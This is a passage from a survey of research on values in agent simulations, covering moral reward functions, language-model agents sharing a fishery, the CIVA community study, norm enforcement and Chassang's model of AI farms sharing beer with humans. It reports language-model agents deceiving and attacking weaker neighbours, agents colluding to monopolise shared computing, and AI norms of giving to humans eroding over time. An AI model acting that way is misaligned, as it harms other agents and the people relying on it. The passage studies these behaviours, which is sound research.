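In the example of the two farms, suppose North's program places South at distance 1. If γ is 1/3, the program's self is three quarters North and one quarter South, the same split as in the paper's own prisoner's dilemma. When South cooperates, North's program assigns 6 to cooperating and 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 to defecting, so it still defects. It switches to cooperating once γ exceeds 1/2. If South were at distance 2, γ would have to exceed about 0.71, because the formula would square γ.

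*An Identity Based Agent Model for Value Alignment* (2024) extends this approach to abstract values. An agent can count a neighbour's payoff, but environmentalism receives none, so the model links each value to measurable "contextual observables", much like the checkable properties in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies. These observables can change with the situation while the identity set stays the same. For an agent that identifies with environmentalism, the observable might be the river's flow when it irrigates and the amount of packaging when it shops. The distances also allow for degrees of commitment, unlike the two fixed types in the irrigation model.

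Identifying with others doesn't by itself make an agent fair. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose identity is one quarter responder values each unit it keeps three times as much as each unit it gives away, so it demands as much as it can get. A responder with the same split never rejects a demand, because it values any division of the money more than a rejection, which is worth nothing to it. Human responders reject about a fifth of first-round demands. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024) tests identity-based agents in this game, then adds a notion of fairness to them.

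### Building in the desired answer

One objection to all these models is that designers can get whatever result they want. The environmentalists in the irrigation model spare the river because the modellers gave them a rule to do so. A faction that favoured strict limits could choose the population, the indicator and the definition of happiness to suit its case.

In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues accept that such choices are unavoidable and morally significant. They warn that a model can become a black box that hides its assumptions, and that in the worst case decision-makers may use it to abdicate responsibility. They propose making the values explicit and assigning duties at three stages.

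In the first stage, designers build the model, choosing the relevant values, the indicators that represent them and how agents make decisions. For social justice in a city's water supply, the paper's indicators include the share of income that households spend on utilities and the proportion of households using less than 100 litres per person per day.

At the second stage, designers check whether the model is fit for responsible use. They should ask whether it represents everyone affected, whether outsiders can audit it and whether its results could be defended in a public hearing. At the third stage, policy-makers use the model, and they need to know its limits and be clear about their purpose. A model that helps people understand a problem may be too crude to predict what a policy will do, but it may still be very persuasive in a negotiation.

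These duties make a rigged model easier to detect, but they don't stop anyone from building one, and they depend on critics with the time and skill to examine it. Practice is also uneven. Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, introduce eight papers on simulated values and urge modellers to state their assumptions. By their own classification, only four of the eight used empirical data about values, three from the European Social Survey and one from interviews.

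The objection is weaker when a model can be tested against data, as in the ultimatum game, where the norm-following agents did not match the human data. The irrigation model had no such test, but its rules are public, so a critic could change them, for example by letting environmentalists who are short of money break the water limit, as productivists do, and see whether the strict limit still makes all of them happy.

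## Agents with different values in social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning agents learn how to behave by trial and error, whereas the farmers in the irrigation model follow rules that the modellers wrote. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward, and over time it learns which behaviour brings the most reward. A designer can build a moral view into that reward, but what the agent learns also depends on how the agents around it behave.

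### Moral views as rewards

An agent learning to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma normally uses its own payoff as its reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the payoff with rewards based on three kinds of moral theory. Under utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its consequences for everybody. Under deontological ethics, it depends on whether the act follows a rule, here a rule against defecting on someone who has just cooperated. Virtue ethics concerns traits of character, and the study based its rewards on equality and kindness, first separately and then together.

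The table applies their formulas to the two farms. Each cell gives the reward of North's program, first for cooperating and then for defecting.

| Type of agent | Reward | South cooperates | South defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 6 or 9 | 0 or 3 |
| Utilitarian | Both payoffs added together | 12 or 9 | 9 or 6 |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or 0 |
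| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness (rescaled to 1) | 1 or 0 | 0.5 or 0.5 |

For the rule-based agent, the columns refer to what South did in the previous season.

The utilitarian and kindness rewards make cooperation the best reply whatever South does. The equality reward makes copying South's move the best reply, which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. The rule-based reward is higher for cooperation after South has cooperated, but is the same for both moves after South has defected. The mixed reward is also the same for both moves when South defects, although this depends on the payoffs. In the game Tennant and colleagues used, a lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4, so the outcome is a little less unequal and the mixed agent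 does better by cooperating.

None of this protects North's farmer if South's program pumps without limit. A utilitarian program for North still holds back, because the total is higher when one farm earns 9 and the other nothing than when both earn 3. North's farmer then earns nothing, even though the program has maximised its reward.

### Which pairs cooperate

Tennant and colleagues had every type of agent learn by playing every other type for 10,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. The agents could see both players' moves from the previous round. They acted at random at first, then relied more and more on what they had learned. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 2.

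| Pair | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Both defect |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in every run |
| Selfish and any other moral type | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Any two of the utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed types | Both cooperate in every run |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in half of the runs |
| Equality and any other moral type | The equality agent exploits the other in 15 to 20 percent of runs |

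The equality agent is the only moral type that a selfish agent can't exploit, but it is also the least reliable partner, partly because it learns slowly. With longer training, it gradually came to cooperate fully, like the other moral types.

The result for the rule-based agent is weaker than it looks, because its decision to keep cooperating with an opponent that always defects seems to come from how the program breaks ties. Against this opponent, the agent's reward is 0 whatever it does, so its estimates, which all start at 0, never change. If the program broke ties the other way, the agent would defend itself by defecting, without ever violating its rule.

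Exploitation also depended on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, selfish agents exploited the cooperative moral types in 56 or 57 percent of runs and cooperated with them in more than 40 percent. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, selfish agents cooperated with these types in more than 55 percent of runs. A designer may therefore be able to protect moral agents by changing the payoffs, as the tax on the two farms did, without retraining any agents.

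### Populations that choose their partners

Agents in a larger population could avoid exploiters if they were free to choose their partners. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with populations of 16. They dropped the mixed type and added four antisocial ones, which are roughly the moral types reversed. For example, an "anti-utilitarian" agent tries to minimize the total payoff, and an aggressive agent earns a reward for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round.

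Cooperation was highest, at about 70 percent, when most agents were utilitarian or kind. It was only about 60 percent when most were rule-based, even though the rule-based agents cooperated almost all the time. The rate was lower because they preferred to play with aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents, which then defected on them.

Rule-based agents choose partners who defected last time because of how they are rewarded. They lose points only for defecting against someone who cooperated last time, so if they always choose a defector, they can't break the rule even when they make a random move. The rule doesn't reward them for seeking out cooperators. Rule-based agents ended up with the lowest payoffs of any type, while their aggressive partners did especially well. In general, prosocial agents earned less than selfish and antisocial ones.

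Equality agents had a more helpful influence. A selfish agent surrounded by them cooperated about 40 percent of the time, while in most populations it cooperated only slightly more often than its random moves alone would produce. Populations with an equality majority still cooperated less overall than those with a utilitarian, kind or rule-based majority.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) imposes one of two partner-selection rules on a population of learners and proves that both rules promote cooperation, provided the learners differ enough in how they behave. If they all behave alike, changing partners makes no difference. Even with these rules, populations in the model can settle in the long run at either pure defection or pure cooperation.

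### Training a language model on moral rewards

These agents were small programs that had no information beyond the game. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the same rewards to a version of Gemma 2, a Google language model, small enough to run on a personal device. A reward formula makes the value explicit, so anyone can read it and object to it, whereas the usual training on human feedback leaves the values implicit.

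The prompt contained a table of payoffs and the moves from the previous round, and the model had to choose its next move. The prompt never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and called the two moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just repeat text about the game from its training data. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

A model trained on its own payoff learned to defect. This was short-sighted, because against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection only 1. Models trained on the utilitarian or rule-based reward learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoff for the first half of training and on a moral reward for the second. Its behavior had only partly changed by the end of training, but when tested it played much like the models trained on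 a moral reward from the start.

The trained models then played four other games, with new names for the moves. The rule-based model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. After an opponent defected, it mostly defected too, which made it harder to exploit than the rule-based agents of 2023. Both had the same rule, but the reward doesn't specify how to respond to a defection, and the two kinds of agent responded differently.

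The utilitarian model transferred less well. It cooperated in every game, including one in which the players needed to defect to get the highest total payoff. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in its training game, rather than to work out which move was best for everyone. The models were also sensitive to labels. Their behaviour changed when the experimenters swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and they tended to answer in the pattern they had learned from the game when unrelated questions offered the same two labels.

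*MoralReason* (2025) later extended the method beyond payoff tables, using reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning about written moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the model's score for agreement with utilitarianism rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and its score for deontological ethics from 0.21 to 0.66, but virtue ethics remained difficult. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and a moral agent would each choose in a prisoner's dilemma, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices instead of learning by trial and error.

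A model's behavior in one game is a poor predictor of its behavior in another. All the models tested in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a common pot. One possible reason is that players can contribute partially to the pot instead of having to choose between full cooperation and none.

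### A lake shared by language-model agents

GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation) was an early test of whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

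Five agents can each catch 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100. If they each catch just 12 tons, 40 tons remain and the lake recovers only to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. That is less than the 60 tons the agents catch each month, so they empty the lake in the third month.

Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept the resource going for twelve months, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 percent of runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their catches. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource going for longer, and agents that could talk to each other overused it less.

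Agents did better with a prompt based on universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The program had calculated that amount from the sustainable catch, so the agents received the result of a calculation along with the moral idea. The improvement doesn't show which of the two they had been missing.

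Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a routine before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first but took less after talking with the others.

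Newer models manage the fishery better than earlier ones. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified version of the scenario. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. When fish were plentiful, 72.5 percent of runs reached the twelfth round, and 52.5 percent did so without any agent starving. When agents could also pass binding laws, the second figure was 75 percent, though the difference might be due to chance. The 13 models in the earlier comparison had an average survival rate of 13 percent. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Rehm added the seven-unit requirement and used only the fishery, which was the easiest of the three original scenarios.

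Restraint has limits when there isn't enough for everyone. In Rehm's harshest setting, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, so modest, equal shares would have left all five short. Without laws, at least one agent starved in every run.

Differences in power also affect whether agents preserve a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) let four agents draw money from a pool that doubles each round up to a limit. Among equals, five of the six models with published figures kept the pool going in every run. The temptation to take more is milder here, because an agent that takes three more dollars gains one point but immediately loses three quarters of a point from its share of what remains. Borah then made one agent a king, who moves last and may take everything that is left. Only GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run. GPT-5, which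 had done so among equals, failed in every run with a king, although all four agents in each group ran on the same model. Testing a model among equals can therefore fail to show how it behaves when it has power over others.

### Communities with more or less of one value

GovSim's agents have the values their model came with. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed agents' values to see how this affected the community. Their simulation, CIVA, has 25 residents that run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each resident has enough resources to live for about eight days and uses about one unit a day. Anyone who runs out is removed.

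Residents earn resources by working in one of three factories, which share their output equally among their workers. A factory with n workers produces this fraction of its maximum:

efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (n − 6)))

The three maximums add up to 25 units a day. If the residents spread themselves evenly, each factory has about eight workers and runs at two thirds of its maximum, so the community produces about 17 units a day but consumes about 25. Residents need a better arrangement before their savings run out. They can explore, exchange messages, give resources away, merge factories, attack one another or raise new residents.

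Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time, and gave the residents no other character or role. The prevalence of a value is the probability that a randomly chosen resident receives the altered prompt. At 100 percent, every resident has it. At 50 percent, about half do, and the rest behave as GPT-4o normally would. The main result is the average size of the population over the whole run, as a fraction of its original size:

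average survival = (1 ÷ T) × (sum of Nₜ ÷ N₀ over all T days)

Here Nₜ is the population on day t and N₀ is the starting population. A community that kept all 25 residents for half the run and only five for the rest would score 0.6.

When every resident's values were altered, benevolence and security mattered most for survival. The population soon collapsed when either was weakened and became stable again when either was strengthened. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference. Surprisingly, weakening tradition produced a short boom and a more stable community.

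Weakening benevolence caused an abrupt change when about a quarter of residents were affected, while strengthening power did so at about three quarters. For most values, the largest shifts came at about half. These thresholds are rough because Zhang and colleagues tested only five levels of prevalence, 25 percentage points apart.

They also estimated how close the community is to collapse. At each population size, they calculated whether the population tends to grow or shrink. It has a stable level, to which it returns after small losses, and a lower tipping point, below which it keeps shrinking. The gap between the two measures how many residents the community can lose and still recover:

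| Change to residents' values | Gap, in residents |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Weaker benevolence | 5.4 |
| Weaker power | 11.2 |
| Weaker tradition | 21.4 |

When agents valued power more, the population stayed lower, but when they valued it less, the community was also more fragile, so these results don't show that less power-seeking is better. Survival is also only one standard for judging a value. Stronger tradition increased cooperation and made wealth more equal, though it slightly reduced the population. Stronger benevolence improved cooperation, equality and communication but slightly lowered output per resident.

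Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, search the residents' messages and actions for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, betrayal and power-seeking. It found more betrayal and deception when residents valued power more strongly, with a correlation of 0.87 for each. In one run with weakened benevolence, a resident identified a weaker neighbour, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard and then attacked. Another resident threatened a neighbour to get resources and attacked when it refused. Less expectedly, benevolence was associated with more flattery, and power with somewhat more cooperation.

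Agents told to prize power were given an "attack" option, so their use of it isn't very surprising. The labels could also be biased, because the labelling model may share assumptions with the model it judged. The collapse of whole communities is more informative, since no prompt mentioned it. But Zhang and colleagues designed CIVA as a stress test in which resources are scarce and nothing restrains violence, which makes benevolence unusually important. They found similar patterns with a model from Mistral, although the exact thresholds depended on the model. The prompts may also have changed more than one value at once.

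### Competition for computing power

AI agents already share one scarce resource, the computing power they run on. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave several agents jobs to run on shared graphics processors. A limited "fast lane" offered cheap processing time, and agents could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. The researchers varied this fee to see how it affected the frequency with which a few agents monopolised the lane.

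Two agents could end up giving each other priority and delaying the others, even though nobody had told them to collude and each was only trying to finish its own work. The agents they crowded out got slower or unaffordable service, and some jobs were never finished.

Huang and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by warning agents not to collude or telling them to behave fairly. They report that this was often not enough, and that agents could keep exploiting others as long as it benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it.

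The contrast with GovSim may arise because the agents' incentives differ. In GovSim, every agent loses if the lake is emptied, so a reminder of the sustainable catch helps an agent that hadn't foreseen the collapse. An agent that has captured the fast lane already understands its situation and would lose by giving the lane up. Huang and colleagues suggest changing the rules instead, through audits or a queue that enforces fair access.

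### When prosocial agents help the group

CIVA's results suggest that more benevolent agents make a better community, while Tennant and colleagues found that selfish agents exploit cooperative ones. Both can be true. Suppose a large number of farms meet in random pairs and play the same game as North and South. A proportion p of the programs always cooperate and the rest always defect:

- A cooperator earns an average of 6p.
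- A defector earns an average of 3 + 6p.
- The average for the whole population is 3 + 3p.

Every additional cooperator raises the group's average earnings, from 3 when nobody cooperates to 6 when everyone does. But a defector always earns 3 more than a cooperator, so each farmer still has a reason to choose a program that defects. When fewer than half of the programs cooperate, the cooperators earn less than the 3 they would have earned if everyone defected.

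This problem mostly does not arise in CIVA. When all its residents are benevolent, nobody is there to exploit them, and when only some are benevolent, the rest are ordinary GPT-4o agents with no instruction to be selfish. Its results therefore provide little evidence about how benevolent agents would fare among determined exploiters. GovSim tests this more directly by introducing a selfish newcomer, and one such agent among five reduced the survival rate by more than a third.

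Being less trusting can protect agents from exploitation, but it can also prevent cooperation. The 2023 equality agents avoided exploitation by selfish agents but failed to cooperate with each other in half of their runs. Conditional cooperation also requires an agent to judge correctly whom it is dealing with.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) shows how much such judgements matter. Each simulated community begins with eight language-model agents: two help everyone, two help those who cooperate, two help only their family and two are selfish. When agents could see each other's moral types, the family-minded agents survived in six of eight runs and the universal helpers in four. The family-minded agents accepted help from the universal helpers and spent their surplus on raising children.

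When the types were hidden, the universal helpers survived in all four runs, while the family-minded agents and the conditional cooperators each survived in two. The conditional cooperators sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and stopped working with them. Universal helpers can't make this mistake because they help everyone. Four runs are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the change in order suggests that any ranking of moral types should state what the agents know about each other.

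## Norms that agents enforce on one another, and whether they survive competition

Agents that cooperate with everyone do badly when others exploit them. In human groups, bystanders often respond by punishing whoever breaks a rule, with anything from a disapproving look to expulsion. This punishment doesn't require an authority like the one that collects taxes in Montes and Sierra's society, but it works only if enough members take part, and members need some way to find out whether enough others do. The practice also has to last, but if successful agents make more copies of themselves, those that avoid the burden of following or enforcing a norm may gradually replace the rest.

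### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly rules". Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else, while following a silly rule, such as a dress code, has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, even if the rule means a lot to the people who follow it.

One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Across nine trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and nine used. Others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

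Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that groups benefit from silly rules because these rules reveal who is willing to punish. In their model, each interaction pairs two members of a group at random, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. Some bystanders are punishers, who punish every violation, and the rest never punish. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they are punishers. Any member can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on.

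Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true proportion, so members estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Interactions over silly rules add to the important ones rather than replacing them. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, and nine of those observations carry no risk of harm.

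The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. Sixty percent of members were punishers, so membership was worthwhile. When members were confident of that figure, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse. Silly rules helped when members were unsure. Both kinds of member began with an estimate of 60 percent, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers a confident member's estimate to 59 percent and an unsure member's to 40 percent, low enough to make leaving attractive. When signals were a small burden and nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75 percent of the unsure groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Unsure groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived.

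Silly rules also helped members leave a bad group. When only 40 percent were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed soonest, which was the better outcome because members lost by staying.

The model assumes that anyone who punishes violations of silly rules will also punish violations of important ones. Real people may be less consistent. A neighbour who complains about an untidy hedge won't necessarily confront a burglar, and if people are inconsistent in this way, the complaint reveals little about whether important rules will be enforced.

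If the model is right, a machine that ignores silly rules could do harm even though each violation is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask but don't answer whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored such rules would make it harder for human drivers to judge how well their group enforces its norms. They also warn that a machine that gives every enforced rule equal weight will make poor choices when it can't follow them all.

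### Learning to punish

The members of these groups know how to punish from the start, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) have to learn it. Eight agents at a time move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 time steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

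A taboo can help by making the consequence immediate. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that other agents can see but it can't. Agents can fire a beam at one another, and the target loses 35 points. The shooter loses 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent and gains 15 for firing at a marked one. Köster and colleagues compared worlds with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with a second taboo on a harmless berry.

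An earlier account of the experiments, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), describes how the agents learned. They never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to avoid the forbidden berries, since they had little reason to do so until punishment was reliable. Agents with two taboos were poisoned less than agents with one and eventually ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

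Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice that the silly rule gives agents in enforcing the important one. Spotting and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents have to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately.

The extra rule also has a drawback, because even a justified punishment takes 20 points from the group as a whole. In the 2020 results, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. A more lasting benefit was more accurate punishment. Some populations with a single taboo went back to punishing the innocent, which took 55 points from the group each time, while populations with two taboos did not.

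The experimenters chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The results therefore show how agents can learn to enforce norms when enforcement benefits them, but not why anyone would enforce a norm when doing so leaves them worse off. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) leaves out punishment. Its agents infer the rules by watching experienced agents, and they keep the rules going as members come and go, but why they comply remains an open question. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly norms to test whether language models can infer rules, such as a minimum message length, from a community's interactions. Arbitrary rules are useful because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

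### A farming economy that can grow without humans

Punishing free riders can benefit a human group, because groups that cooperate tend to prosper. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a harder case, in which agents enforce a norm of giving part of their output to humans. The agents get nothing back, so a population that keeps this norm grows more slowly than it otherwise could.

In his model, AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. Each period has the following steps:

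1. Every barley farm meets a hops farm at random. Each sees the other's type, meaning its principles for sharing and trading.
2. If both agree to trade, they make beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each farm divides its beer between humans and its own expansion.
4. Some farms die, and the survivors compete to replace them. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to what it invested, and the new farm inherits its principles.

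Chassang first analyses this with replicator dynamics, a standard description of how the make-up of a very large population changes. Each type's share of the population grows or shrinks at this rate:

growth rate = (fitness of the type − average fitness) ÷ average fitness

Fitness here is the average amount of beer that a farm of that type invests in expansion. If every trade yields one unit of beer, fitness equals the chance that a trade goes ahead multiplied by the fraction of beer the farm keeps.

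Suppose all farms trade with anyone, but 99 percent are altruists that send half their beer to humans and 1 percent are selfish farms that keep everything. The altruists' fitness is 0.5, the selfish farms' fitness is 1 and the average is 0.505. The selfish share grows at a rate of about 0.98, while the altruists' share shrinks at about 0.01. Whatever the mix, a selfish farm invests twice as much as an altruist, so selfish farms eventually take over.

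### Why chains of enforcement unravel

The farms can defend themselves by refusing to trade. An altruistic enforcer sends half its beer to humans and rejects partners that don't share. A few selfish farms in a population of enforcers find almost nobody to trade with, so they die out.

The norm is vulnerable to farms that share but no longer check their partners. These farms do exactly as well as the enforcers, because every farm they meet shares anyway. Nothing removes them, so their numbers can build up through repeated mutation (random changes in a farm's principles). Once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish newcomer can trade with more than half of the farms and keep all the beer, which gives it a fitness above 0.5. Enforcers trade with nearly everyone but keep only half the beer, so they grow more slowly than the newcomer.

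Enforcers could add a second rule and reject partners that don't enforce the first. But then nobody enforces the second rule, so farms can drop it without losing any trade. A third rule has the same problem. Chassang proves that, for this reason, no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable while humans still receive anything.

A population of purely selfish farms, however, is stable, because a newcomer that shares grows more slowly than the others and one that rejects selfish partners has hardly anyone to trade with.

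### A rule that includes itself

Chassang's altruistic norm enforcers reject any partner that lacks one of their principles, and this rule is itself one of those principles. So a farm that stops checking its partners loses its trade with all the norm enforcers, just as a selfish farm does.

To see how large an invasion this can repel, let s be the fraction of beer that goes to humans and e the fraction of farms that belong to an invading type. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so their fitness is (1 − s)(1 − e). The invaders can trade only among themselves, so their fitness is at most e. Norm enforcers therefore grow faster whenever

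e < (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s)

Farms that give half their beer to humans can repel any invasion by less than one third of the population. That limit rises to about 47 percent if they give away a tenth of their beer and falls to about 17 percent if they give away four fifths, because giving beer to humans reduces the farms' ability to outgrow their competitors.

### Repeated mutation in a finite population

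Evolutionary stability concerns one small invasion of a very large population. Real populations are finite and keep changing, so several unlikely events can occur in a row. Chassang therefore also considers N farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish. Farms die and are replaced one at a time, and occasionally one switches type at random.

If such mutations are rare, nearly all the farms are usually of one type. The long run then depends on how often the descendants of a single mutant take over completely:

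- A selfish farm takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1 ÷ (2 − s)^(N − 1).
- A norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − s) ÷ (2 − s))^(N − 1).

With ten farms and half the beer shared, these chances are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. The first is 512 times the second, so in the long run the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time. This is because selfish farms gain the advantage once they make up a third of the population, while norm enforcers need two thirds. A lone norm enforcer among selfish farms does especially badly because it refuses nearly every partner it meets and gives away half of what little it produces.

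Chassang assumes that mutations are as likely to restore a principle about sharing with humans as to weaken it. He thinks this is optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken such a principle but few random changes would restore it.

Selfish farms would eventually dominate, but this can take an extremely long time. With 100 farms, the same formula gives a selfish mutant about a 1 in 270 quadrillion chance of taking over. If mutations were rare, norm enforcers in a population of that size could last longer than any period of practical interest. How fast agents change therefore matters at least as much as which type eventually dominates.

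### Pragmatic enforcement

Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they keep making sacrifices for a norm that they are too few to uphold. Chassang's alternative is the pragmatic norm enforcer, whose behaviour depends on how common its type is. As a minority, it trades with everyone and shares nothing, like a selfish farm. It begins to reject other types once its own type exceeds a threshold, which must be at least half of the population. Above a second threshold, it begins to share, and it shares more as its type approaches complete dominance.

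If the second threshold is high enough (at least two thirds when full sharing means half the beer), pragmatic farms never do worse than selfish ones. Chassang proves that, if mutations are rare, the population is then entirely pragmatic at least half the time in the long run. In one of his calculations, pragmatic farms start rejecting others once they make up 50 percent of the population, start sharing at 85 percent and share fully at 95 percent. A population of ten farms is then entirely pragmatic about 99 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 0.2 percent for the unconditional norm enforcers.

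However, humans receive nothing from these farms until the farms make up 85 percent of the population. Until then, someone who saw only how much they shared couldn't tell them apart from selfish farms. An agent that may suspend its duties when conditions are bad also has to judge the conditions correctly, and it gains from judging them to be bad. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that every pragmatic farm knows the exact make-up of the population.

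### The same farms run by a language model

Chassang also simulated the economy with language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. He ran ten simulations for each of four starting constitutions, each with 100 farms over 100 rounds. A constitution is a list of up to ten written principles. It is also a farm's only memory, so farms use it to record which seeds grow well.

All four constitutions told farms to avoid rotten seeds. They differed in their rules about sharing and trade:

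- **Altruist:** return at least 50 percent of the beer to humans.
- **Altruistic enforcer:** do the same, and reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40 percent.
- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners that aren't selective about their own partners, including through a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return 50 percent if the partner is committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise, and relax the trading rules if farms returned less than 40 percent on average in the previous round.

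In each round, 40 farms died and the survivors competed for the vacancies. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the latest round's results. Then every farm revised its whole constitution. Chassang set these rates high to speed up evolution and save money.

In the table, alignment is the share of all beer that went to humans over the whole run.

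| Starting constitution | Alignment | Beer to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of the beer than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they rejected so many trades. Pragmatic farms rejected about as many trades but still delivered roughly a quarter more beer to humans.

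Alignment declined over time under every constitution. In the last twenty rounds, it averaged about 6 percent under the three constitutions without the pragmatic rules. Farms' commitments grew weaker or more conditional, or notes about seeds and growth displaced them, but farms rarely became purely selfish. Farms kept rejecting partners for longer than they kept sharing, so late in the runs they were still turning down productive trades while humans received little in return.

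Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced the same ranking, with alignment ranging from 16.9 percent for altruists to 34.4 percent for pragmatic farms. Pragmatic farms also ranked first in single runs with GPT-5 mini, although the norm enforcers did slightly worse than the simple enforcers under one method of revising constitutions.

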